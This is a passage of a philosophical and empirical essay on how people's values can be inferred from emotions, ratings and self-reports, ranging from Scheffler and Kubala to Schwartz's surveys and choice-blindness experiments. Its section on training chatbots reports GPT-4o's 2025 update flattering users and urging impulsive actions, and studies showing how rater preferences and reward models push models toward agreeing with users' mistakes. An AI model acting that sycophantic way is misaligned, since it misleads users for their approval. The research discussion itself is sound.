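The Geneva participants rated principles they endorsed, whereas Rafael, the football fan who thinks professional sport is a waste of time, has the emotions without the endorsement. He is a counterexample to Scheffler's four-part account, which says that valuing something requires believing it has worth, feeling the emotions, seeing them as appropriate, and tending to treat the thing as a source of reasons.

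Scheffler's account of valuing fits an opera lover well. She thinks opera is worthwhile, the end of *Götterdämmerung* makes her ecstatic, and she is disappointed when bad weather cancels a performance. She also gives opera some priority when she plans her week. Someone who cries at the third act but is embarrassed about it would not count as valuing opera, because the emotions have to seem appropriate to the person who feels them.

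Kubala argues that the other three conditions are enough, and describes two ways a person can value something without the belief. In Ignorance, the person hasn't noticed that they value the thing, like Rafael early in the tournament. In Denial, the person knows about their feelings but still says the thing has no value, as Rafael does later.

Another reason to drop the belief from the definition is a problem David Lewis pointed out: defining valuing something as believing it is valuable risks being circular unless the definition can explain what that belief is. If "valuable" just means "worth valuing", the definition explains valuing in terms of itself.

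One objection is that the early Rafael is at least ready to believe that football is valuable, even if he doesn't believe it yet. Kubala replies that the only grounds for saying so are Rafael's new emotions and behaviour. If that's right, we credit him with this readiness because of his emotions and behaviour, so the readiness can't be what makes them count as valuing.

Kubala's other example is a guilty pleasure. A woman watches a trashy television show every week. She looks forward to it, would be upset if the network cancelled it, and doesn't think those feelings are out of place. But she can't name anything good about it. Kubala answers several objections to the claim that she values the show:

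- **She may only value it as a way to relax.** People who value something only as a means give it up without a sense of loss once they find another means. She admits that other shows would probably be more relaxing, but this is the one she wants to watch.
- **She may believe that it is good without realising it.** People have many beliefs they have never considered, such as that the moon isn't made of cheese, but these follow from other things they believe. Nothing else she believes implies that the show is good. She could have picked up the belief passively, but again the only evidence for it would be her feelings and habits.
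- **She can't experience her feelings as appropriate unless she thinks the show is good.** People experience anger as appropriate when someone insults them, and sadness as appropriate when a friendship ends, though they don't think that insults or endings are good.
- **She may believe that it is good for her personally.** A tattered childhood doll has this kind of value, because no one else can have the same relationship to it. But anyone could become attached to the show in the way she has.

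The third reply is not very convincing. Sadness at the end of a friendship seems appropriate because the friendship was good. Kubala is more convincing when he says that the show's cancellation would seem to her to merit sadness just because she is emotionally vulnerable to it. The fourth reply is also open to objection, since she might well agree that the show is good for her in the ordinary sense that she enjoys it. But Kubala only needs to claim that she doesn't think it is good in general, and the example supports that.

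Svavarsdóttir gives a more domestic example of someone who cares about having very clean and neat surroundings but doubts that this has great value. Such people are common, and despite their doubt they feel uneasy in a friend's messy flat and content after an hour of scrubbing.

If valuing doesn't require the belief, it might consist of the emotional part alone. Rossi and colleagues defend a view of this kind in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*. Philosophers generally use "sentiment" for a lasting emotional attitude, such as love or respect, that leads to different emotions as circumstances change. Other emotional accounts equate valuing with a single attitude, such as caring, but Rossi and colleagues hold that "valuing" refers to a whole class of sentiments, so there are as many ways of valuing things as there are types of sentiment.

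Anyone who uses emotions as evidence of what a person values has to know which sentiment to look for. Suppose Ines loves her daughter and respects her old cello teacher. She will worry if her daughter is an hour late home, but not if the teacher is. She still values the teacher, but her respect shows itself in other ways, such as embarrassment at playing badly in front of him. Hatred seems to be a sentiment too, but it is unclear whether hating a rival is a way of valuing him. It might be a way of valuing him negatively.

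### Feelings as evidence about one's own values

People can also learn about their own values from their emotions. John Wentworth and David Lorell have developed a model in which people have beliefs about their own values and revise those beliefs from experience. For example, people often say they thought they wanted something until they tried it and found it disappointing. They are reporting a mistake about their values, not just a change in what they feel like doing. In the model, people correct such mistakes by using reward as evidence, where reward means the pleasant or unpleasant signals that the brain produces in response to things.

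Their main example is a person who eats escamoles, a Mexican dish, for the first time:

1. The dish tastes good. The person takes this as evidence that escamoles are worth having, and raises their estimate of how much they value them.
2. Someone explains that escamoles are ant larvae. The person imagines a mouthful of squirming larvae, feels disgusted, and lowers the estimate.
3. Someone else says that escamoles are very healthy. The person already believes that they value health, so the estimate goes up again, this time without any new feeling.
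4. On reflection, the person decides that they would feel disgust at almost any insect in their mouth. The disgust is therefore poor evidence about their values, and they partly reverse the second step.

The last step is an instance of what statisticians call explaining away. When an observation has two possible causes, learning that one of them was at work makes the other less likely. Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose that before hearing about the larvae, the person thinks there is a 30% chance that eating escamoles conflicts with something they value. Suppose also that they would certainly feel disgust if it did. If disgust is otherwise rare and would occur only 10% of the time, feeling it is strong evidence of a conflict:

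0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1) ≈ 0.81

If they have an automatic aversion to insects that would produce disgust 95% of the time anyway, the same feeling tells them almost nothing:

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 0.31

By the same reasoning, Ines's tears at a recital are much weaker evidence that she values the cello if her daughter is playing than if the cellist is a stranger.

The model is appealing because it explains how people can doubt their own feelings without ignoring them. But they have to tell which feelings reflect their values and which have some other cause, and this is harder than the example suggests. The person treats disgust at insects as an automatic reaction and enjoyment of the taste as a sign of what they value. Liking fatty, salty food is arguably just as automatic. Someone could also value not eating insects, and their disgust would then reflect that value.

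Steven Byrnes, a researcher who has written extensively about how the brain produces motivation, raised a deeper difficulty. Saying that people learn about their values implies that there is a fact to learn and that their beliefs get closer to it over time. Byrnes agrees that desires shift as people think and gain experience, but doubts that they converge on anything. Another reader asked where values themselves come from, as opposed to beliefs about them. One of the authors replied that people value many different things, and that some of their beliefs about values may correspond to something real while others don't. He added that it isn't yet clear what this correspondence consists of.

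*Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, a later post by the same pair, offers a fuller answer. It describes a television showing a computer-generated object called a squirgle. No squirgle exists, but a viewer can still discover a scratch on it and predict that the scratch will be there later. The squirgle counts as a thing because "one object, seen from many angles" describes the pictures much more briefly than a list of every pixel. Similarly, a person's values are a thing to the extent that one consistent set of values would briefly describe the rewards their brain produces. Wentworth and Lorell accept that someone's rewards might turn out to be a jumble, in which case that person would have no values to learn about.

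This makes it possible to distinguish a change in values from a change in beliefs about values. Pregnancy and ageing alter people's rewards for years, so they are best described as changing people's values. A man who thinks he wants power by any means, and then finds himself squeamish about trampling on a colleague, has instead learned about the values he already had, because he would have been squeamish all along.

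The answer works better for present values than for future ones. In the discussion below the post, one reader imagines a child who comes to find hard, dutiful work rewarding because friends admire it. If the child's parents had encouraged puzzles instead, the child would have come to enjoy solving them. Each upbringing could produce an orderly set of rewards with a short description, so by this standard the child would have real values either way. But the standard doesn't determine which values the child was approaching at age three, and Byrnes had a similar doubt.

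Drugs are another difficult case. Wentworth and Lorell compare the rush from a drug to a television whose left half has turned solid blue. A viewer would conclude that the set is broken, not that half of the squirgle has become a blue square. A reader objected that some people who take the drug say it is awesome and want more, while others call it an intrusion on their real desires. The reader thought the two groups differ in whether they like the idea of themselves pursuing the drug, which social pressure can influence. The person who calls the drug an intrusion may therefore not see their own values any more clearly than the person who wants more.

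### Yearning and its exceptions

*Human Values ≠ Goodness*, Wentworth's 2025 essay, turns this into a simple method of imagining things and noticing how much yearning they stir. The things he yearns for include a great night of dancing, fighting physically with friends, and a mathematical framework for understanding the insides of minds. Imagining the framework gives him a mild "ugh" at first, because he has tried to build one and failed. He feels the yearning only when he sets that aside and pictures the finished product.

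A reader described a twelve-year-old girl who thinks crop tops with giant sweatpants are wonderful because older teenagers wear them. Wentworth answered that the girl values the style if the style itself stirs the feeling, and values being liked if the feeling is about being liked. Deciding whether Rafael values football or the excitement of the tournament is the same problem. The girl's yearning alone doesn't show which she values, so someone would have to see whether she still wants the clothes after the older teenagers stop wearing them.

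The essay's readers also proposed harder cases, including a sadist who takes great pleasure in torturing animals but has learned from everyone around him that it is wrong. By Wentworth's test, the sadist values torturing animals, and the essay seems to imply that he should do more of it in the long run. Wentworth largely accepted this. He noted that a sadist might refrain to keep his friends, but said that people in a world where nearly everyone enjoyed torturing animals should, by their own values, torture them.

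This is a serious objection to the advice, but not to the test, because people can value terrible things and a test of their values should detect that. The case does show that yearning is only part of the emotional evidence. If the sadist also feels guilty afterwards, appraisal theory would suggest that he has moral standards he cares about. Wentworth's test also leaves out fear, disgust and hatred, which another reader pointed out are signs of a person's values too.

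#### Heroin, wanting and liking

In the same discussion, a reader compared two people who live where others disapprove of what they want: a heroin addict, who yearns for heroin more than anything else, and a gay man, who yearns for relationships with men. Both have learned to be ashamed. The reader argued that Wentworth's test treats them identically, even though they plainly differ in an important way. The reader's explanation was that the addict is right to think he doesn't want to want heroin, whereas the gay man is mistaken about what he wants to want.

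Scheffler and Kubala's requirement that people experience their emotions as appropriate wouldn't distinguish the two men either, because each experiences his yearning as shameful. To tell them apart, we would have to find out where the shame comes from. If the people around them stopped disapproving, the gay man's shame might disappear, but the addict might still wish to be free of heroin because it is destroying his health and his friendships.

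Wentworth told a different reader that drugs such as heroin can overwrite a person's values. People normally want to avoid this beforehand, he said, but once it has happened, they have no particular reason from their own point of view to undo it. This is hard to reconcile with the broken television, unless a single rush is a fault in the signal and a long addiction is a new signal. But many addicts who have used heroin for years want to stop, so their old values can't have vanished entirely.

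Brain research gives another reason for caution about yearning. Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson studied rats that had lost nearly all the dopamine in the parts of the brain that drive reward-seeking. The rats made no effort to eat and would have starved beside their food. But when the researchers put sugar solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as normal rats do. The rats seemed to like the sugar without wanting it. Berridge and Robinson think addiction produces the opposite pattern, in which repeated use makes the brain's wanting system increasingly sensitive to the drug while the pleasure stays the same or fades.

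Pleasure and motivation are less clearly separate in people. *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019), by Laura Ferreri and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 27 people listened to music after taking different drugs. Levodopa, which increases dopamine, raised both their pleasure in the music and their motivation to hear more. Risperidone, which blocks dopamine, lowered both. Music may be unusual, because much of the pleasure lies in anticipating what comes next.

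Even an imperfect separation is a problem for a test based on yearning alone, because yearning is a form of wanting. An addict could yearn intensely for something that gives him little pleasure. A better test would also include how he feels while using it and afterwards.

#### Things a person already has

In the last kind of exception, by contrast, people value something but yearn for it little. People don't seem to yearn for things they have and expect to keep. One of the essay's readers wrote that a new relationship feels far more exciting than the same relationship ten years later, although it is much more valuable by then. Another reader cares a great deal about having a room to sleep in but feels almost nothing when thinking about it.

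One reply was that people should plan for more good feeling in the long run, and pursue some unexciting things because they lead to exciting ones. That may be sensible advice, but it doesn't fit the relationship, because the reader didn't describe a partner of ten years as a means to later excitement.

Appraisal theory offers a better explanation. Emotions respond to events that help or harm what a person cares about, and on an ordinary day in the tenth year of a relationship, no such event is happening. To test this, the person could imagine a phone call from a hospital about the partner, instead of imagining life with them. The reader with the room acknowledged that the prospect of losing it might well bring out some feeling.

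But asking about loss also has weaknesses. The heroin addict would be terrified of losing his supply. Someone in an unhappy marriage may dread its end because they fear loneliness or can't afford the rent. A person who imagines losing something has to ask what exactly they would miss, the same question that came up about Rafael and the girl with the sweatpants. If Ines imagines losing the cello and mostly feels sad that she would no longer be a musician, she might mainly miss the title.

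## Approval, criticism and ratings as effects of valuing

Ines's friends can hear what she praises and complains about, but they can't see what she feels when she imagines losing the cello. People also give feedback on things they will never own or do. Ines might admire a stranger's bowing in a video, or write an angry letter about the closure of a music school in a town she has never visited. She gains nothing in either case, so self-interest is a less likely explanation than it is for her pride in her daughter. Feedback is also easier to compare than feeling. Few people could say whether they were sadder last March or this March, but Ines can listen to two recordings in one evening and say which is better.

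Valuing something leads to praise only through several steps, and things other than a person's values can interfere at any of them. Before Ines praises her daughter's cello playing, she has to recognise the sound from upstairs as practice, judge that it is going well, decide to say something, and find words that her daughter will take as praise. She may be more generous than usual if her mother-in-law is in the room, and when she is tired she may call out "lovely" without having listened. If she is cross about an unwashed plate, she may criticise a flat note that she would usually ignore. And if the school sends home a form with marks from one to three, she has to give a three whether she thinks the playing is very good or astonishing.

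Approval and criticism also depend on expectations. Experiments have found that people reward and punish a robot they are training according to how well it does relative to what they expected. Music teachers seem to do the same. They praise a beginner for a clean scale and criticise a gifted pupil for a dull concerto, though the concerto is far better music.

Feedback also depends on which question the person is answering. Ines could judge an accordion competition fairly without caring about accordions. Her marks would show which contestants play well, and Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call this a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgment. She would be applying a standard without being invested in it, like the reader who thinks the Icelandic sagas are valuable but has no feeling for them.

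### What comparisons can measure

Researchers usually analyse comparative ratings with a formula that goes back to work by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952. If v(A) and v(B) stand for how much a person values two things, the chance that the person rates A above B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(v(A) − v(B))))

The number b measures how closely the ratings follow the person's values. If b is zero, the person is equally likely to pick either option. If b is very large, they almost always pick the one they value more.

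Suppose Ines compares many pairs of recordings, each with one warm-toned cellist and one precise cellist, and picks the warm one 73% of the time. The formula then implies that b times the difference in value is about 1, because 1/(1 + exp(−1)) ≈ 0.73, but it doesn't determine b or the difference separately. Ines might care a little and answer carefully (a difference of 1 with b = 1), or care twice as much and answer carelessly (a difference of 2 with b = 0.5). Asking her a thousand more times would make the 73% more precise but wouldn't show which of these is true.

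Other comparisons help somewhat. If Ines also picks the precise cellist over a rough-toned one 73% of the time, the two differences are equal, and the formula predicts that she will pick the warm cellist over the rough one about 88% of the time, which an observer can check. Ratings can therefore show how one difference compares with another, as long as b stays the same. But if Ines is tired in the evening and her b falls from 1 to 0.5, her 73% drops to 62%, and an observer who didn't know she was tired might think she liked warm-toned cellists less than before.

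The formula also has no zero point. It uses only differences, so adding ten to every value leaves the predictions unchanged. Ines's ratings would be the same whether she loved all three cellists or found them all tedious. Ratings alone therefore can't distinguish a value from a mere preference, such as preferring Cheetos to nachos.

Consistency is a poor measure of strength anyway. Offered £10 or £10.01, most people would take the extra penny every time, and with a fixed b the formula would turn that into an enormous difference in value. Wavering is just as hard to interpret. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe someone choosing between a democratic country where they risk severe poverty and a secure one with no political freedom. If this person picks each country half the time, the formula treats the two as equally good. But if they really were equal, a slightly cheaper flat in one of them should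 settle the matter, and it probably wouldn't. The person may just have no ranking to report. (Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have shown that inferring goals from behaviour has a more general problem of this kind.)

### Treating every response as a choice

In *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) use a single method to treat many kinds of human response as evidence of one hidden reward. The reward is a score for each thing a robot might do, reflecting what the person wants from it. Interpreting a response requires knowing which options the person was choosing from and what each option would mean for the robot's behaviour. The formula for comparisons, extended to more than two options, then gives the probability of each response.

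Someone who switches a robot off could have left it running, so they presumably preferred stopping it to whatever it was about to do. Shoes lined up by a front door are also evidence of a preference, because somebody could have left them in a heap. A robot that hears "Do not go into the water" could obey by never moving, but a person who wanted it to stay still would have said so.

Ines's remarks can be read in the same way. If she could have said nothing about her daughter's practice but chose to praise it, the praise is some evidence that she values it. If she usually comments and one evening doesn't, her silence is also evidence. But it is hard to know what her options were. The night before a concert, she may not consider criticism an option, and then her praise shows very little. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that an observer who gets the options wrong may draw the wrong conclusion.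 They also assume that a single reward lies behind all the responses, which someone using feedback to define values would need to establish.

### Ratings in the training of AI

Companies that train chatbots have tested feedback as a stand-in for values on a much larger scale than anyone else. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of replies to the same request. Researchers use these comparisons, usually with the formula above, to fit a reward model that predicts which replies people will prefer. They then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score higher. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most didn't define values and relied heavily on preferences instead.

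In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the company had started training on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give to replies. Before the launch, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, while some expert testers said that it felt slightly off. OpenAI sided with the users and launched the update, then began withdrawing it three days after the rollout was complete.

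A thumbs-up records how someone reacted to one reply, usually soon after reading it. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed the model's flattery on too much focus on "short-term feedback". A man who enjoys hearing that his business plan is brilliant may also value frank advice, and he may not find out for a year whether the reply was frank or only pleasing. Still, the episode is not a clean test of ratings, because the update combined several changes. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

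#### How much raters favour agreement

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured the tendency in three collections of human ratings. They used an AI grader to score how much each reply agreed with the user, from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched human judges in about 92% of 398 test examples.

| Collection | Who gave the ratings | Preferred reply agreed more | Agreed equally | Agreed less |
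|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid workers imagining that they had written the request | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public comparing chatbots | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries, in a study of diverse values | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Raters in the first two collections leaned towards agreement by 10.6 and 8.6 percentage points, and those in the third by only 1.5. Some of this is harmless, because a reply should agree with a user who is right. Cases where the user made a mistaken claim about morality or personal relationships are more revealing. In these cases, raters leaned towards agreement by 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF, but slightly preferred the less agreeable reply in Community Alignment.

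The three groups read different conversations and had different instructions, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues think these differences affect the result. Someone picking a favourite chatbot may be answering a different question from someone taking part in a study of values, even when they click the same button. We therefore can't safely conclude that the people in Community Alignment value honesty more.

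Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that a rater might prefer an agreeable but false reply because it seems kinder or because the rater shares the user's mistake. A rater who cares a great deal about accuracy but believes that catgut strings come from cats will mark down a reply that correctly says they come from sheep. Her rating will reflect her false belief, not a lack of interest in the truth. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the problem is worse when the person who asked the question also rates the answer, as ChatGPT's users do.

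They also show how training can magnify a slight lean. In an invented example, raters choose the agreeable reply 55% of the time, so the formula (with b = 1) gives it a reward about 0.2 higher. Training multiplies the odds of a reply by exp(strength × reward), where strength is how hard the training pushes towards high rewards. With a strength of 10, a chatbot that used to agree half the time will agree about 88% of the time.

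To test how often real reward models favor replies that give in to the user, Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a previous one. For each question, they generated 64 replies that gave in and 64 that corrected the user, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The replies that gave in had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many replies made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the others. Training a system hard to raise a rating may therefore make that rating a worse guide to what people value.

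Tired raters could also distort the results. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that random lapses average out over many ratings, but a shift that pushes most raters the same way does not. Suppose rested raters choose a soothing reply over an accurate one 40% of the time, and exhausted raters choose it 70% of the time. If each group supplies half the ratings, the soothing reply wins 55% of the comparisons, and collecting ten times as many ratings under the same conditions wouldn't change that. The effect is still a hypothesis, and they have proposed tests for it but have not yet run them. They also note that most of the public evidence of strain comes from people who screen harmful content, not from people who compare replies.

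### Asking for the criteria behind a choice

Another approach is to ask people what they look for when they choose, instead of collecting their verdicts. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), by Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, follows the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria for choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend may check that it is open and that it is intimate enough for a proper conversation. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because it is part of what the person cherishes about the friendship.

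This approach requires more detail than the standard value questionnaires. By this definition, two people who both say they value honesty have different values if one considers how strong the evidence is for what they are saying and the other considers whether the words feel true to who they are.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried the method on 500 Americans, chosen to match the country in age, sex and politics. Each participant picked one of three questions that a user might put to ChatGPT. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, one from the parent of a ten-year-old who wouldn't do his homework, and one from someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. The study then went as follows:

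1. A chatbot asked what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. If the participant replied with a slogan or a rule, the chatbot asked what good the rule protects, or for a story from the participant's own life, or about somebody they admired.
2. The chatbot summarised what the participant paid attention to on a "values card", which the participant could correct.
3. The participant read three AI-written stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers combined these answers into a map of which values people thought wiser in which situations.

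The process typically took 15 minutes, and 97% of participants got a card. Of those surveyed, 89.1% felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought their value had a fair place on the map.

The one full interview that Klingefjord and colleagues publish is less reassuring. The participant first says that abortion is murder, then recalls thinking they were pregnant in college and says they would have had an abortion. They describe being scared, considering how others would feel, and looking to the Bible for guidance. The card, "Religious Adherence", lists "feelings of loyalty and blessing", which the participant never mentioned, and leaves out the fear and the concern for others. When the participant objects that they could not encourage people to follow other religions, the chatbot says that the card only concerns its interactions with them, although the study was pooling everyone's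 cards into a shared map. The participant finally accepts the card, "but only with fellow Christians".

Participants endorsed cards at almost the same rate whether the cards were written for their own question (38.2%) or for the other two (38.3%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this as a sign that the values apply beyond the situations they came from, but it could also mean that the cards are so general and pleasant that people would endorse them for almost anything. The stories about wisdom raise a similar worry, since the researchers instructed the AI to make each change of value look like a plausible improvement. They acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people.

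Defining values as criteria that people use in choosing is also awkward in Ines's case, because the cello then counts only to the extent that it affects her choices, and on most evenings it doesn't. An interviewer could ask about the two evenings a year when she does play, or about why she paid for her daughter's lessons. The answers might show that she values beautiful sound, or patience, or being the kind of mother who passes something on.

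Zhi-Xuan and colleagues agree that preferences come from something deeper. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person first evaluates the options by several separate standards, then weighs those standards against one another as far as possible, and then decides. When Ines picks a recording, she might judge its tone, accuracy and feeling, but the 73% measures only the outcome. Her old teacher could produce the same percentage because he dislikes one cellist's vibrato. They would then disagree about the next recording, and no one could have predicted this from their earlier ratings.

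Zhi-Xuan and colleagues draw the more radical conclusion that AI developers should treat ratings as evidence of what makes a good assistant, and that the people affected should agree on the standard for one. Raters who judge whether a reply is helpful or harmless are applying such a standard, much as Ines applies one to accordionists. Treating ratings this way avoids mistaking a rater's verdict for the rater's own values. But Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also think a good assistant has to understand and respect the values of the person it is helping. Someone would therefore still have to find out what Ines values by some means other than her marks for the accordionists.

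## What people say is important to them

The simplest way to find out what Ines values is to ask her. If the cello matters to her, she will probably say so, provided she understands the question, thinks of the cello, and has no reason to hide the answer. It is harder for her to express how much it matters, because some people call many things "very important" and others call very few things that. Psychologists have tried to get around this by asking people to compare values with one another, or by giving everyone the same scale.

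### Rankings and ratings

The psychologist Milton Rokeach gave people two lists of 18 values and asked them to rank each list by importance. One list contained goals, such as freedom, and the other ways of behaving, such as being honest. Ranking made people choose between values, which suited Rokeach's view that to hold a value is to prefer one thing to its opposite. Moors, Vriens and colleagues (2016), in *Two of a kind*, contrast this view with the older one of Clyde Kluckhohn, who called values "conceptions of the desirable". On Kluckhohn's view, someone could hold all 18 values on a list equally, and ranking them would force that person to invent differences.

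A ranking also doesn't show how much a person cares about each value. Someone who would give up a career for any of the top ten values could produce the same list as someone who would give up very little for them. People also can't rank values that aren't on the list, and the psychologist Shalom Schwartz objects that Rokeach left out tradition and power.

Schwartz's own survey has people rate 56 values as guiding principles in their lives, on the scale from −1 to 7 that the Geneva students used for protecting nature. He groups the answers into ten broad values, including security, achievement, benevolence and self-direction. People with little schooling found the survey difficult, so he later wrote short portraits of imaginary people. One describes a man who wants to be rich and own expensive things. Respondents tick one of six boxes, from "very much like me" to "not like me at all", and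 the survey never uses the word "values". Schwartz explains in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* that respondents start with the portrait and compare it with themselves, because people who start by thinking about themselves remember many traits that the portrait doesn't mention and may overlook the one that matters.

None of the portraits mentions a cello. Ines's attachment to hers might raise her score for achievement, self-direction (which covers creativity) or universalism (which includes "a world of beauty"), or it might not affect any of them. Schwartz designed the questionnaire to measure broad goals that apply in most situations, but much of what people value is particular, such as one instrument or one friend, and the ten scores don't show it.

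People can rate everything as important, so researchers usually centre the answers by subtracting each person's average rating from each of that person's ratings. Suppose Ines gives achievement 5 out of 6, and her average for all the portraits is 5.2. Her teacher gives achievement 4, and his average is 3. Ines's raw rating is higher, but after centring she scores −0.2 and he scores +1, so achievement ranks higher among his values than among hers. Schwartz considers the correction essential because people use scales differently, and because he thinks behaviour depends on how people trade values off against one another.

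Each person's centred ratings add up to zero, so, like rankings, they can't show that one person cares more about everything than another does. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that the average that centring removes may contain real information. In a survey of 54,673 adults in 29 European countries, people with higher average ratings were somewhat more likely to report a sense of direction in life (a correlation of 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect match) and to feel positive about themselves (0.24). Borg and Bardi suggest that these people may be more guided by values in general. But some people may give favourable answers whether the question is about a portrait or their own life, and these correlations can't rule that out.

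Researchers have long disagreed about whether it is better to have people rank their values or rate them. In *A test of the form-resistant correlation hypothesis*, Krosnick and Alwin (1988) found that some people avoid hard choices by rating everything as highly and equally desirable. When they left these people out, ratings gave much the same results as rankings, and they concluded that ranking may be the better method. In *Rankings, ratings, and the measurement of values*, Maio, Roese and colleagues (1996) had the same people rank and rate 42 values, and favoured ratings. Moors and colleagues questioned people about work twice, two months apart, and varied the format. Many people had similar priorities whether they ranked or rated. The choice of format therefore seems to matter most for people who rate everything alike. Some of them may not be trying very hard, but others may really value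 several things equally.

### Imagining a thing without its consequences

A high rating doesn't show why something is important. People may call money very important when they only care about what it buys. Spencer Greenberg, who founded the website Clearer Thinking, tries to separate what people value for its own sake (their intrinsic values) from what they value only for its effects. In a test that *Valuism* describes, people first learn what an intrinsic value is. They then rate 92 things from −1 (not something I value), through 0 (I value it only because of what it causes), to 5 (an incredibly important intrinsic value). The test draws on more than 3,000 possible intrinsic values, which the team sorted into 22 categories, according to Muir (2020).

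People can decide between 0 and a higher number by imagining that the thing exists but brings about nothing else they care about, and asking whether they would still value it. Greenberg's example is a pile of food that nobody else wants and that provides no nutrition or pleasure. Most people would say it is worthless, so they value food only as a means. But most would value feeling happy even if nothing came of it.

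It can be hard for people to tell what they value for its own sake. Greenberg (2018), in *Intrinsic Values*, describes someone who imagines having a heap of gold coins. He remembers to rule out using them to buy a pirate ship, but still assumes he could turn the gold into a statue of himself. He concludes that he values gold for its own sake, when he only values the statue. In an earlier study of 60 possible values, participants had to pass a short quiz and give a reasonable definition of intrinsic value. Clearer Thinking's *Which intrinsic values set different demographic groups apart?* (2018) reports that these requirements removed about 30% of the data. Greenberg's team still expected the remaining answers to be only correlated with what people intrinsically value.

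Ines might also struggle with the test. Clearer Thinking's *Your intrinsic values* (2023) contains an invented conversation in which Jordan repeatedly has to explain the reasons for practising the violin so much. Jordan plays to express emotions, which brings a deeper connection with the self and a sense of release, and these bring happiness and inner peace. The article concludes that, of everything mentioned in the conversation, Jordan intrinsically values only happiness and peace. By the same reasoning, Ines may never have valued the cello for its own sake.

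That conclusion is premature, because Jordan may value the violin both for what it brings and for itself, and a series of "why" questions brings out only the first kind of value. Asking Jordan to imagine playing without the consequences would be a better test, but someone has to decide what counts as a consequence. If Ines imagines playing the cello without the sound, the feeling of playing well and the memories of old concerts, all that remains is moving a bow across strings for an hour, which she probably wouldn't value. But the sound is surely part of playing the cello rather than a consequence of it. Two people could disagree about what counts as a consequence, and their ratings wouldn't show it.

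It might be more useful to ask Ines whether she would miss the cello if swimming gave her the same happiness and peace. The woman with the guilty pleasure would miss her trashy television show in this way, even if another show relaxed her more.

### Reasons people give and answers they never gave

Jordan's answers also assume that people know why they value things. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often don't know the causes of their own behaviour. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings laid out in a row and said which was best. The pairs were identical, but 12% of shoppers chose the pair on the far left, 17% the second, 31% the third and 40% the pair on the far right. No one mentioned position as a reason, and when the researchers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had made a difference.

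Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour with whatever reason seems plausible. They suggested that the shoppers favoured the last pair because they habitually looked at everything before deciding. But their argument was about causes, and they accepted that people know a good deal about their own feelings and evaluations. So Ines could be right that the cello matters to her but wrong about why.

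A Swedish experiment raises doubts about the evaluations too. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, stopped 160 people in a park and asked them how far they agreed with 12 moral statements, from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated statements of general principle, and the rest rated statements about current issues. The participants then read some of their answers aloud and explained them.

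Participants responded to the statements on a trick clipboard. When they turned over the first page, a slip of paper with some of the statements stuck to the back of the board, uncovering reversed versions of those statements underneath. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden from monitoring e-mail to fight crime and terrorism now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted.

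Participants caught only 47% of the reversals, even counting cases where they said afterwards that something had seemed wrong. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversed answer. Three raters who didn't know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations and agreed that 53% of the participants had clearly argued for the opposite of their earlier view at least once.

Some of these people had definite opinions. The answers whose reversal they missed averaged 2.8 or 7.2, depending on the direction of the reversal, and they missed 31% of the reversals even when they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general noticed no more reversals than others did. But the more strongly people agreed or disagreed with a particular statement, the more likely they were to notice that their answer to it had been reversed.

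Hall and colleagues are reluctant to say that the original attitudes weren't real, since that would mean half of all Swedes have no view on the most prominent moral issues of the day. Another possibility is that the trick changed people's verdicts but not their values. A woman who values both privacy and safety could sincerely argue for or against monitoring e-mail. This explanation works less well for the general principles, one of which was that society should put protecting people's personal integrity above promoting their welfare. The trick reversed that order, and participants were no better at noticing such reversals, catching 44% of them compared with 50% for the current issues.

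The main criticism of such experiments is that people may notice a switch and not mention it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) asked 64 people across two experiments to choose between pairs of pictures. The researchers sometimes showed them the picture they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants' pupils widened when they saw the wrong picture, whether or not they reported the switch. They also failed to report some of the switches they had detected. Grassi and colleagues conclude that participants were reluctant to speak up rather than blind to their own choices. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* reports a similar gap. Participants detected only 19% of the switches at once but 61% overall, and most of the later reports came in retrospect.

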